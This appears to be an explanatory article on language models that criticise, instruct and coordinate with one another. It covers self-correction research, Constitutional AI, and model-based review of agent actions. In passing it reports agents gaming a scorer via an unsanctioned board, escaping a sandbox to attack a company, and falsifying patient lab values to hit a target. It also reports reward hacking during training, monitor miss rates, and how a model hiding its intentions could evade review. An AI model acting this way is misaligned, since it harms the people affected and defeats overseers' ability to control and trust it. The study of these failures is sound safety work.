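# Language models that criticise, instruct and coordinate with each other: how such systems behave and what this means for safety

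## What the systems are: models that read the output of models

A language model is a computer program that replies to text with text. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude made these models familiar as conversation partners, but many systems now call a model many times for one job and pass the text from one call into another. Much of what a model writes therefore goes to a model and never to a person. In some of these systems, the model criticises its own draft and revises it. In others, it writes a list of tasks and works through them, or hands parts of the job to copies of itself. By the autumn of 2026, the largest groups had thousands of copies. This matters for safety because a mistake or an unwanted instruction passes between calls in the same way as useful work, and people see only a fraction of the text.

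### Models, contexts and agents

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine which text it produces for a given input. In ordinary use these stay fixed, and the model works like a mathematical function. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), writes this as f(p) → a, where the model f receives an input text p and returns an answer a. The model stores nothing from the call after it ends. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because the software around it puts the earlier conversation in front of each new question. A model's context is all the text it can read when it produces its next output, and every model has a maximum context length.

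The software around the model is called the scaffold (van Duijn and colleagues call it the "harness"). It is ordinary code that assembles the context, calls the model, stores the reply and runs tools. A tool is any program the model can use, such as a web search or a command that tests software. To use one, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the context.

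When this runs in a loop until the job is done, the model and scaffold together make an agent. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reserves the word in its guide *Building effective agents* for systems in which the model decides what to do next. It calls a system a workflow if programmers have fixed the order of the calls in advance.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context. A company can run thousands of instances of one model at once. They have identical parameters, but none can read another's context unless the scaffold copies text between them or gives them a shared file or forum.

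In all the arrangements that follow, text produced by one model call enters the context of another. Since the model keeps nothing between calls, the mechanics barely change whether the second call goes to the same instance a moment later, a fresh copy, or another company's model. The word "self" in terms like "self-reflection" is therefore used loosely. Van Duijn and colleagues call the term somewhat anthropomorphic and leave open whether the model or the harness does the reflecting. A customer's complaint, a test log and another instance's advice also all reach the model as text, and only labels in the text and habits from training lead it to treat one passage as an order and another as information.

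### One fault, six arrangements

Suppose a subscription billing program charges some customers twice when they move to a more expensive plan. A programmer has the complaint from customer support and a few thousand lines of code, and wants the bug fixed.

The programmer can paste both into a chat window and ask for a single answer. The model writes a corrected version of the code and the programmer reads it. (Even here the model produces its text piece by piece and reads what it has written so far, but no scaffold stands between the writing and the reading.)

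With self-criticism, the scaffold puts the first repair into a new call and asks what is wrong with it. The model writes a criticism saying that the new code stops the second charge but also stops the refund for the old plan. A third call receives the code, the repair and the criticism, and writes a revised repair. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods from 2023, work roughly like this. The programmer may read only the last version. If the scaffold also runs the billing program's tests, it adds their results to the context. These results come from running the code, whereas the criticism is the model's opinion of it.

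A model that writes its own task list later reads that text as instructions. Suppose the model is now an agent with access to the files. It first writes a plan to reproduce the double charge, find the function that creates invoices, change it and run the tests. The scaffold saves the plan and puts it into the context of every later call. The agent is both the writer and the reader of the plan, and the programmer may never open it.

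To hold a vote, the scaffold gives five instances the same complaint and the same code. Their answers can differ because a model picks its words partly at random. Five repairs would seldom match line for line, so the scaffold has each instance name the function that causes the double charge, because short answers are easier to match and count. No instance reads another's answer. An ordinary program counts the answers, and the scaffold puts the most common one into the context of a sixth call, which writes the repair.

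An orchestrator is an agent that divides the job among subagents. It reads the complaint and writes three assignments: one subagent traces how the program creates invoices, one searches the records for affected customers, and one writes a test that reproduces the fault. Each subagent reads its assignment and any files it opens, then writes a report. The orchestrator reads the three reports, writes the repair and sends the programmer a summary. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams at building web applications. Each team's lead agent could run up to five subagents at once, and subagents could not create their own. Every call to the model sent the subagent's context again, because the model keeps no memory between calls. In the most expensive set-up, which used Claude Opus 5.5, the subagents together read a median of 224 million tokens (word fragments)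 of this repeated text per application, and the lead agent read 17 million.

In a swarm, nobody divides up the work. Forty agents receive the complaint, the code and access to a forum. One posts that the double charge affects only customers who upgrade on the day of their invoice. A second reads the post and confirms it. A third announces that it will write the test, but a fourth misses the announcement and writes the same test. Any agent can read what any other writes, and the programmer ends up with a long forum and possibly a working repair. In 2026, Anthropic ran a similar system to search for security flaws. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese digest of the study, describes 45 agents, each on its own virtual machine, that shared one forum and all received the same task of searching 15 open-source projects. They could review one another's findings, and a separate agent judged whether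 each reported flaw was new and real.

Coordination is harder in a swarm than under an orchestrator. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools that take a defined request and return a defined result, but they struggle when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

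### How many models, how many instances, whose goal

The phrase "multi-agent system" conflates three questions: how many different models take part, how many instances of them are running, and who set each instance's goal. The answers differ in almost every case of the billing example.

| Arrangement | Different models | Instances | Who sets the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | One | One | The programmer |
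| Self-criticism | Usually one | One, or more if the critic starts with a fresh context | The programmer |
| Self-written task list | One | One | The programmer sets the goal, the model sets the steps |
| Vote | Usually one | Five, and one more for the repair | The programmer |
| Orchestrator with subagents | One or several | One for the orchestrator and one for each subagent | The programmer for the orchestrator, the orchestrator for the subagents |
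| Swarm | One or several | Tens to thousands | The programmer at the start, then partly the agents through their posts |

The number of models bears on how much agreement is worth. Five copies of one model are five instances with the same training behind them, and five votes for the wrong function may reflect one blind spot. A team need not be uniform, though. In the systems that *SwarmBench* (2026) tests, the orchestrator specifies four things for every subagent it creates: a role, an underlying model, a set of tools and a starting context. So one team can contain several models. (*SwarmBench* calls such a team an "agent swarm" although a single orchestrator directs it. The narrower sense, a group without a chain of command that the operator has fixed, keeps the forum case apart.)

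The number of instances determines how information is spread among them. In the vote, every copy receives all the information for the task but none of the other copies' work. Under an orchestrator, a subagent's report may omit a fact that the orchestrator needs, and the rest of the team then does not have it.

The number of goals can change while the numbers of models and instances stay the same. The programmer asked for a repair, but if the model's task list also includes refunding everyone who paid twice, the system has an extra goal. Agents given separate goals can also come to share some. In July 2026 OpenAI gave a large number of agents separate tasks from ExploitGym, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. *Who Taught the Models to Do That?* (Breunig, 2026), drawing on an investigation by the evaluation group METR, recounts that at least 1,200 of them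 used a message board that nobody had sanctioned and joined in shared projects to trick the scoring program. OpenAI had planned for single agents with individual goals, but they behaved as a swarm and got some of what they worked on from each other's posts.

### From prompts to training

The early methods needed no new kind of model. In 2022 researchers found that models solved more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt, the text given to the model, led them to write out intermediate steps; one such prompt just added "Let's think step by step". Self-consistency, the majority vote described above, appeared the same year, as did ReAct, which alternated reasoning with actions such as looking up a fact. Self-Refine, Reflexion and the first popular task-list agents, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, followed in 2023. With a few exceptions, such as Self-Instruct, which turned a model's own text into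 training data, these methods changed prompts and scaffolds but not the model's parameters. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that adding or removing a comma in a prompt sometimes decides whether a method works at all.

By the middle of 2025 companies were selling products that worked this way. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes several in its essay *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). Grok 4 Heavy ran several instances on the same task. Claude Research had a lead agent and subagents that searched separately, and its prompt fixed the agents' roles and how many subagents to start for a given kind of question. Claude Code instances could edit the same code, so one might undo another's work.

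Epoch AI predicted that training would replace these hand-written arrangements. It argued that instances working in parallel finish sooner, try more approaches and each keep a shorter context. As tasks grow, the instances can no longer work in isolation, because they work on the same files and benefit from each other's findings. Someone then has to decide how many to start, how to split the work and what to do when two of them conflict. A prompt written beforehand cannot cover every case, while an agent in the middle of the task has the relevant information. The prompt "Let's think step by step" fell out of use once developers trained models to reason without it, and Epoch AI expected that instructions about teamwork would also fall out of use as laboratories use more computing power for training by trial and error. It expected major announcements within a year or two.

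Epoch AI concedes that the gains cost money, since Claude Research used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, and that they depend on tasks that split cleanly into parts. The precedent is also weaker than it appears. When a model reasons alone and gets a sum right, training can reinforce the whole chain of reasoning, but when a team gets the right result, it is unclear which members contributed to it. Two subagents may have done well and a third badly, with the orchestrator correcting the third's mistakes.

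The first well-documented case met exactly this difficulty. In February 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a model that learned to create and direct subagents through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The team's answer was to train only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on saved earlier versions of the model, which stayed frozen, and the orchestrator received their output as it would receive the result of a web search. Its reward had three parts:

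r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because without it the model tended to revert to working alone. This reward can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns its score in a way the designers did not intend. Here, the orchestrator could start many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so eventually only the final result is rewarded.

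The team also measured time by the slowest branch. If three subagents take 4, 5 and 20 steps in parallel, the stage counts as 20 steps plus the orchestrator's own. Splitting the long branch lowers the count, but adding a short fourth branch doesn't change it. According to Kimi's announcement, the system can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps, without predefined roles.

The forecast partly came true in under six months. The orchestrator learned to manage the subagents, but they never learned to work with one another.

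It is harder to establish how far other companies have gone. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey from May, found that Kimi was the only public industrial case in its collection with disclosed training of the orchestrator. It cites OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code only as evidence that products use subagents. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced a setting called "ultra" that coordinates four agents in parallel by default, but did not explain how the model learned to do this. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 delegates to subagents better when it is not told to delegate, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports, but disclosed little about the model's training.

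Companies state their intentions more openly in job advertisements. In a listing that Breunig quotes, OpenAI's post-training team says it trains models to "collaborate with people and other agents". Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Agents* describes a team that wants Claude to coordinate with groups of agents at many scales, whether through a better harness or further training. A later version, which the job site Zero G Talent reposted, includes building reinforcement learning environments "to train groups of Claudes". These listings leave little doubt that both companies intend to train models to work with other agents, but they don't prove that any particular released model went through such training.

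By October 2026 both companies supported lead agents and subagents as a built-in feature. That month ClawBeat's *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), a summary of an essay by the management scholar Ethan Mollick, described how thousands of OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents took 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages. People set the high-level goals and redirected the work once.

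## Self-reflection: a model criticising and revising its own answers

Self-criticism is the easiest arrangement in the billing example to measure. The model answers every question once before the criticism and once after it, so a researcher can count how many wrong answers the revision corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. Published results often give only the difference between the two counts, which has made the method look better or worse than it is.

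Self-reflection means that a model criticises its own output and revises it in response. The model usually looks for mistakes, but it can also check a draft against rules of conduct, and several copies of a model can criticise one another. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, call it "intrinsic self-correction" when the model has only the question, its answer and what it learned in training. Most of the dispute about whether models can correct themselves concerns this case.

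A model can also catch a mistake while it is still writing. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, gave models a problem about a worker who earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, and changed the figure to 1.5 in the half-written solution. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated with 1.5, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and redid the calculation, without a scaffold prompting it to review its work. This is longer reasoning within one answer, whereas in self-reflection the model completes its first answer and then receives a new prompt to judge it.

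Revising an answer also differs from sampling many answers and taking a vote because it can produce an answer that no instance has already given. However, the revision starts from a draft that may mislead the model.

External feedback, such as a failed test, a search result or a customer's complaint, adds information the model did not have. Many systems described as self-correcting depend on such feedback, including one of the two best-known methods of 2023.

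### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Self-Refine is the basic version. As in the billing example, it uses three calls, all to the same model, to write a draft, criticise it and revise it. The scaffold repeats the criticism and revision until the criticism lists nothing more to fix or the loop reaches a set number of rounds. In the original experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 5 to 40 percentage points higher with the loop than with a direct answer, depending on the task.

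*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a signal of success or failure and a memory. An agent attempts the task, and an evaluator, which may be a simple program or another call to a model, scores the attempt. After a failure, a model reads the record of the attempt in a separate call and writes a lesson in ordinary language. The agent then restarts the task with the lesson in its context. The scaffold keeps only the last one to three lessons so that the context doesn't overflow.

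One example from the Reflexion paper is set in AlfWorld, a household text game, where the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, took the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. It then wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it took the mug first anyway, stayed at desk 1 and succeeded. So its diagnosis was partly wrong, and the useful part of the lesson was the lamp's location. Over repeated attempts, agents with Reflexion completed 130 of 134 AlfWorld tasks.

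Reflexion became famous for its results in programming. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, GPT-4 solved 80% alone and 91% with Reflexion. The model wrote up to six tests for each exercise, and the scaffold ran the code against them. On MBPP, a similar set, Reflexion lowered the score from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues attributed the difference to the tests. Of the programs that passed every self-written test, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. When a wrong program passed, the loop stopped early and submitted it.

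They also tested the parts of the method separately, on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. It solved 68% with tests and written reflection, and 60% with tests but no reflection. With reflection but no tests it solved only 52%, because it could not tell when its program was already right and kept editing it. Eight points are only four programs, so the sizes of these differences mean little, but later, larger experiments also found that models spoiled correct answers by revising them.

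### The arithmetic of revision

Let p be the share of first answers that are right. Revision spoils a share f of the right answers and repairs a share r of the wrong ones. The new accuracy is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)r

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right (p = 0.8). When it revises its answers, it corrects 30% of the 20 wrong ones (r = 0.3), which is six. If it also spoils 5% of the right ones (f = 0.05), it loses four and ends with 82 right. If it spoils 10% (f = 0.1), it loses eight and ends with 78. The model corrects errors equally well in both cases, but the small difference in how often it spoils right answers determines whether revision raises or lowers its score.

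Revision improves accuracy only if r, the share of wrong answers the model repairs, is greater than f · p/(1 − p), where f is the share of right answers it spoils and p is the share of first answers that are right. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this requirement rises steeply as first answers improve. The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 3 when 75% of first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a model that spoils more than one right answer in 19 loses accuracy even if it repairs every error. Stronger models may also be worse at repairing their errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose remaining errors are deeper.

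If the scaffold repeats the loop with the same f and r each time, accuracy stops changing when the number of spoiled answers equals the number of repaired ones, or pf = (1 − p)r. Solving for p gives a limit of r/(r + f). In the example, the limit is about 0.86 with f = 0.05 and 0.75 with f = 0.1. The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so a model that starts above it gets less accurate with each round as it approaches the limit.

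Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same result in other symbols. Their "confidence level" is 1 − f and their "critique score" is r. They write the accuracy after t rounds as

Acc_t = Upp − αᵗ(Upp − Acc₀)

where Acc₀ is the initial accuracy, Upp is r/(r + f), and α is 1 − f − r. The distance to the limit therefore shrinks by the factor α each round. With f = 0.05 and r = 0.3, α is 0.65, and the second round takes the example from 0.82 to about 0.83. Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single round and compared the predicted curve with five rounds of actual revision, on eight models and eight datasets. The curves matched closely. When they set the initial accuracy artificially high or low, the models still ended up at about the same level. (They call the limit an upper bound, which is true only for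 a model that starts below it.)

The theory assumes that f and r stay constant. This is reasonable for a single question if the model sees only its latest answer, as it did in these experiments. It is less obviously reasonable across a whole test, because the model fixes the easy errors first and the harder ones remain. Yang and colleagues found that the assumption held well enough on their data. But their prompt only asked the question again, with no written criticism, and a loop that keeps old criticisms in its context could behave differently. The order of changes also matters, because a later round can undo a correction. In *BiVerify* (2026), a method for correcting mathematical answers over several rounds, 288 wrong answers became right at some point, and 27 of them were wrong again by the end.

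The values of f and r for a given model can also vary with the prompt. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included supporting material from another model, it broke 100.

### Why the early gains shrank

Huang and colleagues asked where the reported gains had come from. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other models answer a question, then review the answer and answer again with the review in the context, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

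In one version, the experimenters used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right, as some earlier studies had done. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Stopping this way sets f to zero in the formula, so accuracy cannot fall. Learning that an answer is wrong also eliminates one of the question's five options.

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions fell to 38.1% after one round. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. That conclusion is a little stronger than the GPT-4 figures support. As Reitich shows, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 in the first round, so it must have changed between eight and 17 right answers to wrong ones. The totals fit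 equally well whether it corrected none of its nine original wrong answers or all of them.

Huang and colleagues found another source of apparent gains in Self-Refine. On a task that involved writing text containing a given list of concepts, its loop of criticism and revision had raised the score from 44 to 67, but the criticism prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and the loop then lowered the score to 75.1. The extra calls also count against self-criticism, since one round takes three. When an earlier version of GPT-3.5 instead used three calls to answer each GSM8K question three times and take a vote, its score rose from 76.7% to 82.5%.

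The main reply came a year later, when Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blamed two features of the experiments. One was the instruction to "find problems", which pushes a model to change its answer whether or not there is a problem. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field" when asked where one can find a snake in tall grass. When told to find problems with this answer, it wrote that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". The other feature was temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Randomness is especially harmful when the model must answer "right" or "wrong" before giving its reasons.

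Liu and colleagues set the temperature to zero and compared the old prompt with a neutral one that asked the model to verify whether the response was the most appropriate. GPT-4 averaged 89.1% before revision, 80.5% after revision with the old prompt, and 89.7% with the neutral one. Llama 3.1 averaged 73.8% before revision, 62.1% with the old prompt, and 74.8% with the neutral one.

The prompt therefore explains much of the damage. Temperature explains less. Changing it barely affected GPT-4, and Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4-Turbo at temperature zero and still seen its score on GSM8K drop from 91.5% to 88.0%. They had also tried a milder prompt, with which the same model lost only half a point, and this supports the reply. But the reply established little. With a neutral critic, GPT-4 gained about half a point but needed two extra calls. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer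 CommonSenseQA without any reasoning and then revise, it scored 75.92%, exactly what it scored when it reasoned step by step from the start. Some of the benefit of self-reflection may therefore come simply from thinking for longer.

### Training, and models that reason before they answer

If prompts cannot reliably stop a model from changing right answers to wrong ones, training might. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts to revise its answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the trained model repaired 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5%. The larger improvement was in leaving right answers alone, with changes from right to wrong falling from 15.8% to 1.4%. After training, the model's second attempts were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first.

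The study also tried a simpler approach, in which a model learns to imitate pairs of wrong and corrected answers. That model repaired a fixed set of faulty programs nearly as well as the one trained with SCoRe. But when it revised its own programs, it did worse than a model without this training, which suggests that correcting its own mistakes is a different task from correcting someone else's.

Reasoning models can revise their work before they give a first answer. Their developers train them by reinforcement learning to write out long working before they reply, and this working often includes checks and changes of direction. Silver and colleagues compared reasoning models with others by planting errors in the models' own half-finished solutions. On GSM8K, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 solved 96% of problems normally and 89% with a planted error. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96% to 43%, and the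 small model Command R7B fell from 88% to 11%. These figures probably overstate how well all three models correct their own mistakes, because an arithmetic slip inserted from outside may be easier to notice than a plausible mistake of the model's own. The skill could also be narrow, since QwQ, another reasoning model, recovered to 66% when it continued its own working but only 24% when it continued another model's.

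A separate round of criticism should then have less left to do. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, measured this on five models released well after the GPT-4 experiments, with no tools or answer key. They report the changes as shares of all questions. Dividing by the numbers of right and wrong first answers gives r and f:

| Task and model | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Right answers spoiled (f) | Right after revision |
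|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Mistral Large | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 65.0% |
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles (multiple choice), Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |

SAT is a logic problem (unrelated to the American school exam) in which the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every condition in a logical formula. Finding them can take a long search, but checking a proposed set only requires putting the values in. The test also used the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines. On these, Claude Haiku 4.5's second answer was right 23% of the time when its first had been right and 12% of the time when its first had been wrong, so revising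 was not much different from answering afresh. By the formula above, further rounds would bring Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to about 37% and no higher.

On the reasoning benchmark, revision raised scores more on subtasks whose answers were easier to verify. With results pooled across the five models, revision raised the score on every benchmark, even in word games with no single right answer. In Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, four of the five models did better after revising. The fifth, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower.

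Some measured gains from self-correction don't come from correcting mistakes. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) examined two large recent models, Hy3 and Nemotron. On 200 GSM8K problems, a second pass raised Hy3's score by eight points. But 28% of its first replies had no answer the scoring program could read, probably because the model reached its length limit first. When both replies had a readable answer, the answer never changed. The gain came from the second pass finishing incomplete replies, which the scoring program counted as self-correction. Nemotron changed 2.5% to 2.7% of its answers on two tasks, but the good and bad changes cancelled out.

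### Is checking easier than solving?

Huang and colleagues raise the basic objection to self-correction by asking why a model that can correct its answer did not give the right one to begin with. The usual reply is that checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. But this helps a model only if checking is easier for the question at hand, with the means the model has. The model must also catch its own errors without rejecting its right answers, and be able to write a better answer once it has found an error.

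In the billing example, a test can move a customer to a more expensive plan and count the charges. The test runs quickly and requires no understanding of the invoice code, so checking the repair is easier than making it. It also catches errors that the model would miss, because its result does not depend on the model's own judgement of the program. The weak point is the choice of tests. If no test covers refunds, a repair that breaks them will pass, which is how Reflexion lowered the score on MBPP. In the Rust experiment, failed tests alone did not raise the score. It rose only when the model also wrote down what the failures meant, so self-reflection helped there by interpreting external feedback. The SAT example shows that a model can sometimes do without this feedback if the check is a mechanical procedure that it can carry out in text.

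Suppose a model has learned the wrong year for a treaty. A person could check the year in an encyclopedia, but a model without a search tool can only recall it again from the same parameters that produced the mistake. If it recalls the same year, its critique will miss the error. A prompt that requires the model to find a problem may lead it to change the wrong year, but it will also lead it to change correct ones, because the model has no independent way to tell them apart.

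HotpotQA comes close to this case, because Huang and colleagues gave the models no documents to consult. GPT-4 answered 49 of 100 questions correctly at first. Its score was still 49 after one round of self-criticism and fell to 43 after two. When the researchers used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was correct, the score rose to 59. GPT-4 could therefore produce at least ten more correct answers, but it had no reliable way to identify which answers to change.

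Liu and colleagues point out that models sometimes give a wrong answer although they have the right knowledge, and a second look can repair such a slip. This can explain why the first answer was wrong, but a slip and a false belief look the same in the text. Looking the fact up resolves either kind of error, but the correction then relies on external feedback. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, found gains with and without outside resources, and steadier gains with them.

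The same division appears in agents. Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira (2026), in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, added a "self-reflection module" to an agent playing ScienceWorld, a text game of elementary science experiments, and its average score rose from 51.67 to 64.33. The module relied mostly on a fixed program that compared each proposed action with the list of actions possible at that moment and blocked about 20 actions per game. It called a model as critic only when the agent seemed stuck, a little more than once per game. When the researchers raised the limit on critic calls from three to six, the agent's score fell to 52.95, close to its score without the module.

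## Self-review as a safety check

Suppose the agent repairing the billing program cannot reproduce the double charge with test data. It finds an administrator's password in a configuration file, logs in to the live customer database and copies some real accounts. The repair it then writes may pass every test, but no test can determine whether it should have used the password, because that depends on what the programmer had allowed.

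Developers often have a model answer this question too. The reviewer can be the same instance that used the password, which still has the whole job in its context, including its reasons for logging in. A fresh instance of the same model reads only what the scaffold passes on, such as the programmer's request and the command. A different model also has different training, although two models from one company may share much of their training.

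### Constitutional AI

Having models review their own conduct began as a way to produce training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an Anthropic assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels identifying which answers were harmful. They wrote 16 principles, and models judged answers against them.

The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. It then criticised and revised its answer in the same kind of loop as Self-Refine, but with instructions to look for anything harmful, unethical or illegal. It wrote that a break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and its revised answer advised against it. The researchers ran four rounds of this on each of 182,831 requests,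 picking a principle at random for each round. They then trained a model on the requests and revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers, so that it would give answers like the revised ones straight away.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful. Large models did almost as well when they rewrote the answer without criticising it first.

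In the next stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each request. A separate "feedback model" read both, along with one of the principles, and chose the less harmful answer. A preference model, which scores answers, was trained on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness. The assistant was then trained by reinforcement learning to score well. Human raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human feedback alone. With too much of this training, though, it became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile requests.

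Later methods give models more of this work. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, which can then be used to train future versions. The new constitution explains the reasons behind its rules, whereas the old one listed separate principles. In deliberative alignment, described in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a strong reasoning model receives a request with the relevant safety policies and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model then learns to imitate both, so that it identifies the relevant policy and reasons about it before giving its first answer.

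Training can still work when some reviews are wrong. If most revisions improve on the drafts, a mistaken criticism adds one poor example among hundreds of thousands. A single mistake matters more when the reviewer decides whether a command may run, because some commands cannot be undone.

### Reviewing an action before it runs

Coding agents have usually asked the user before running a risky command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer the option of having a model make this decision instead of the user.

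*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of this check. The coding agent Codex works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. When Codex needs to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent reads the request, considers what the user wanted and what the action would do, and approves or blocks it. If it blocks the action, it gives a reason so that Codex can look for a safer way. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which blocked seven. Codex then found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

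Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier, which at first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A quick pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower pass with written reasoning looks again at whatever the quick one flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for "overeager" actions, in which the agent is trying to help but does more than the user would approve. The login to the customer database would be one. Both companies have also tested their reviewers on artificial cases:

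| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's auto-review | Artificial overeager actions | 9.7% |
| OpenAI's auto-review | Artificial attacks through planted instructions (three kinds) | 0.7% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic's auto mode, later version | Dangerous commands planted in a study of 1,053 testers | 11% |

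The tests differ too much to rank the two products, but the miss rate is highest in the only row that covers real actions by a company's own agents.

OpenAI also tested its reviewer on recorded runs from a real incident. The agents that worked on ExploitGym in July 2026 also broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while auto-review was not running. In its technical report that August, OpenAI said that, in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. That is encouraging, since each run gave the reviewer several chances and Codex stops automatically after repeated refusals. But a live agent, unlike a recorded one, can try something else when it is blocked, and these agents were unusually persistent.

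Auto-review also checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues say that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Does the model know the rule, and does it notice?

The case for self-review rests on four premises: the model knows the rule, notices when its own work breaks it, reports the breach, and does not miss the same cases when reviewing as when writing.

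There is good evidence that models can recognise when an action breaks the rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios in which breaking a rule would help them reach a target. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. Another 25 had laboratory values of 10.5, just over the limit of 10. The agent overwrote all 25 values with lower ones on the grounds that they "might be data entry errors". The rate of serious violations ranged from 0% to 62.8% of runs across the models. When the researchers later asked the models to judge their own runs, seven of the 11 that had committed violations called at least 82% of them unethical.

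So most of these models committed the breach but could recognise it when asked afterwards. This supports a separate review step, because the question alone brings out knowledge that the agent did not act on. It is also evidence against trusting an agent to stop itself.

However, a model can have the right rule and still fail to apply it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

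Whether a model notices faults in its own work depends on where the work appears in its context. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write code and then rate it in the same reply, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a fresh context with the code presented in the user's message. They scored how well the ratings separated code that passed its tests from code that failed, where 1 means that every working program was rated above every broken one and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same reply. When models rated code in the conversation where they had written it, their ratings rose mainly for code that failed.

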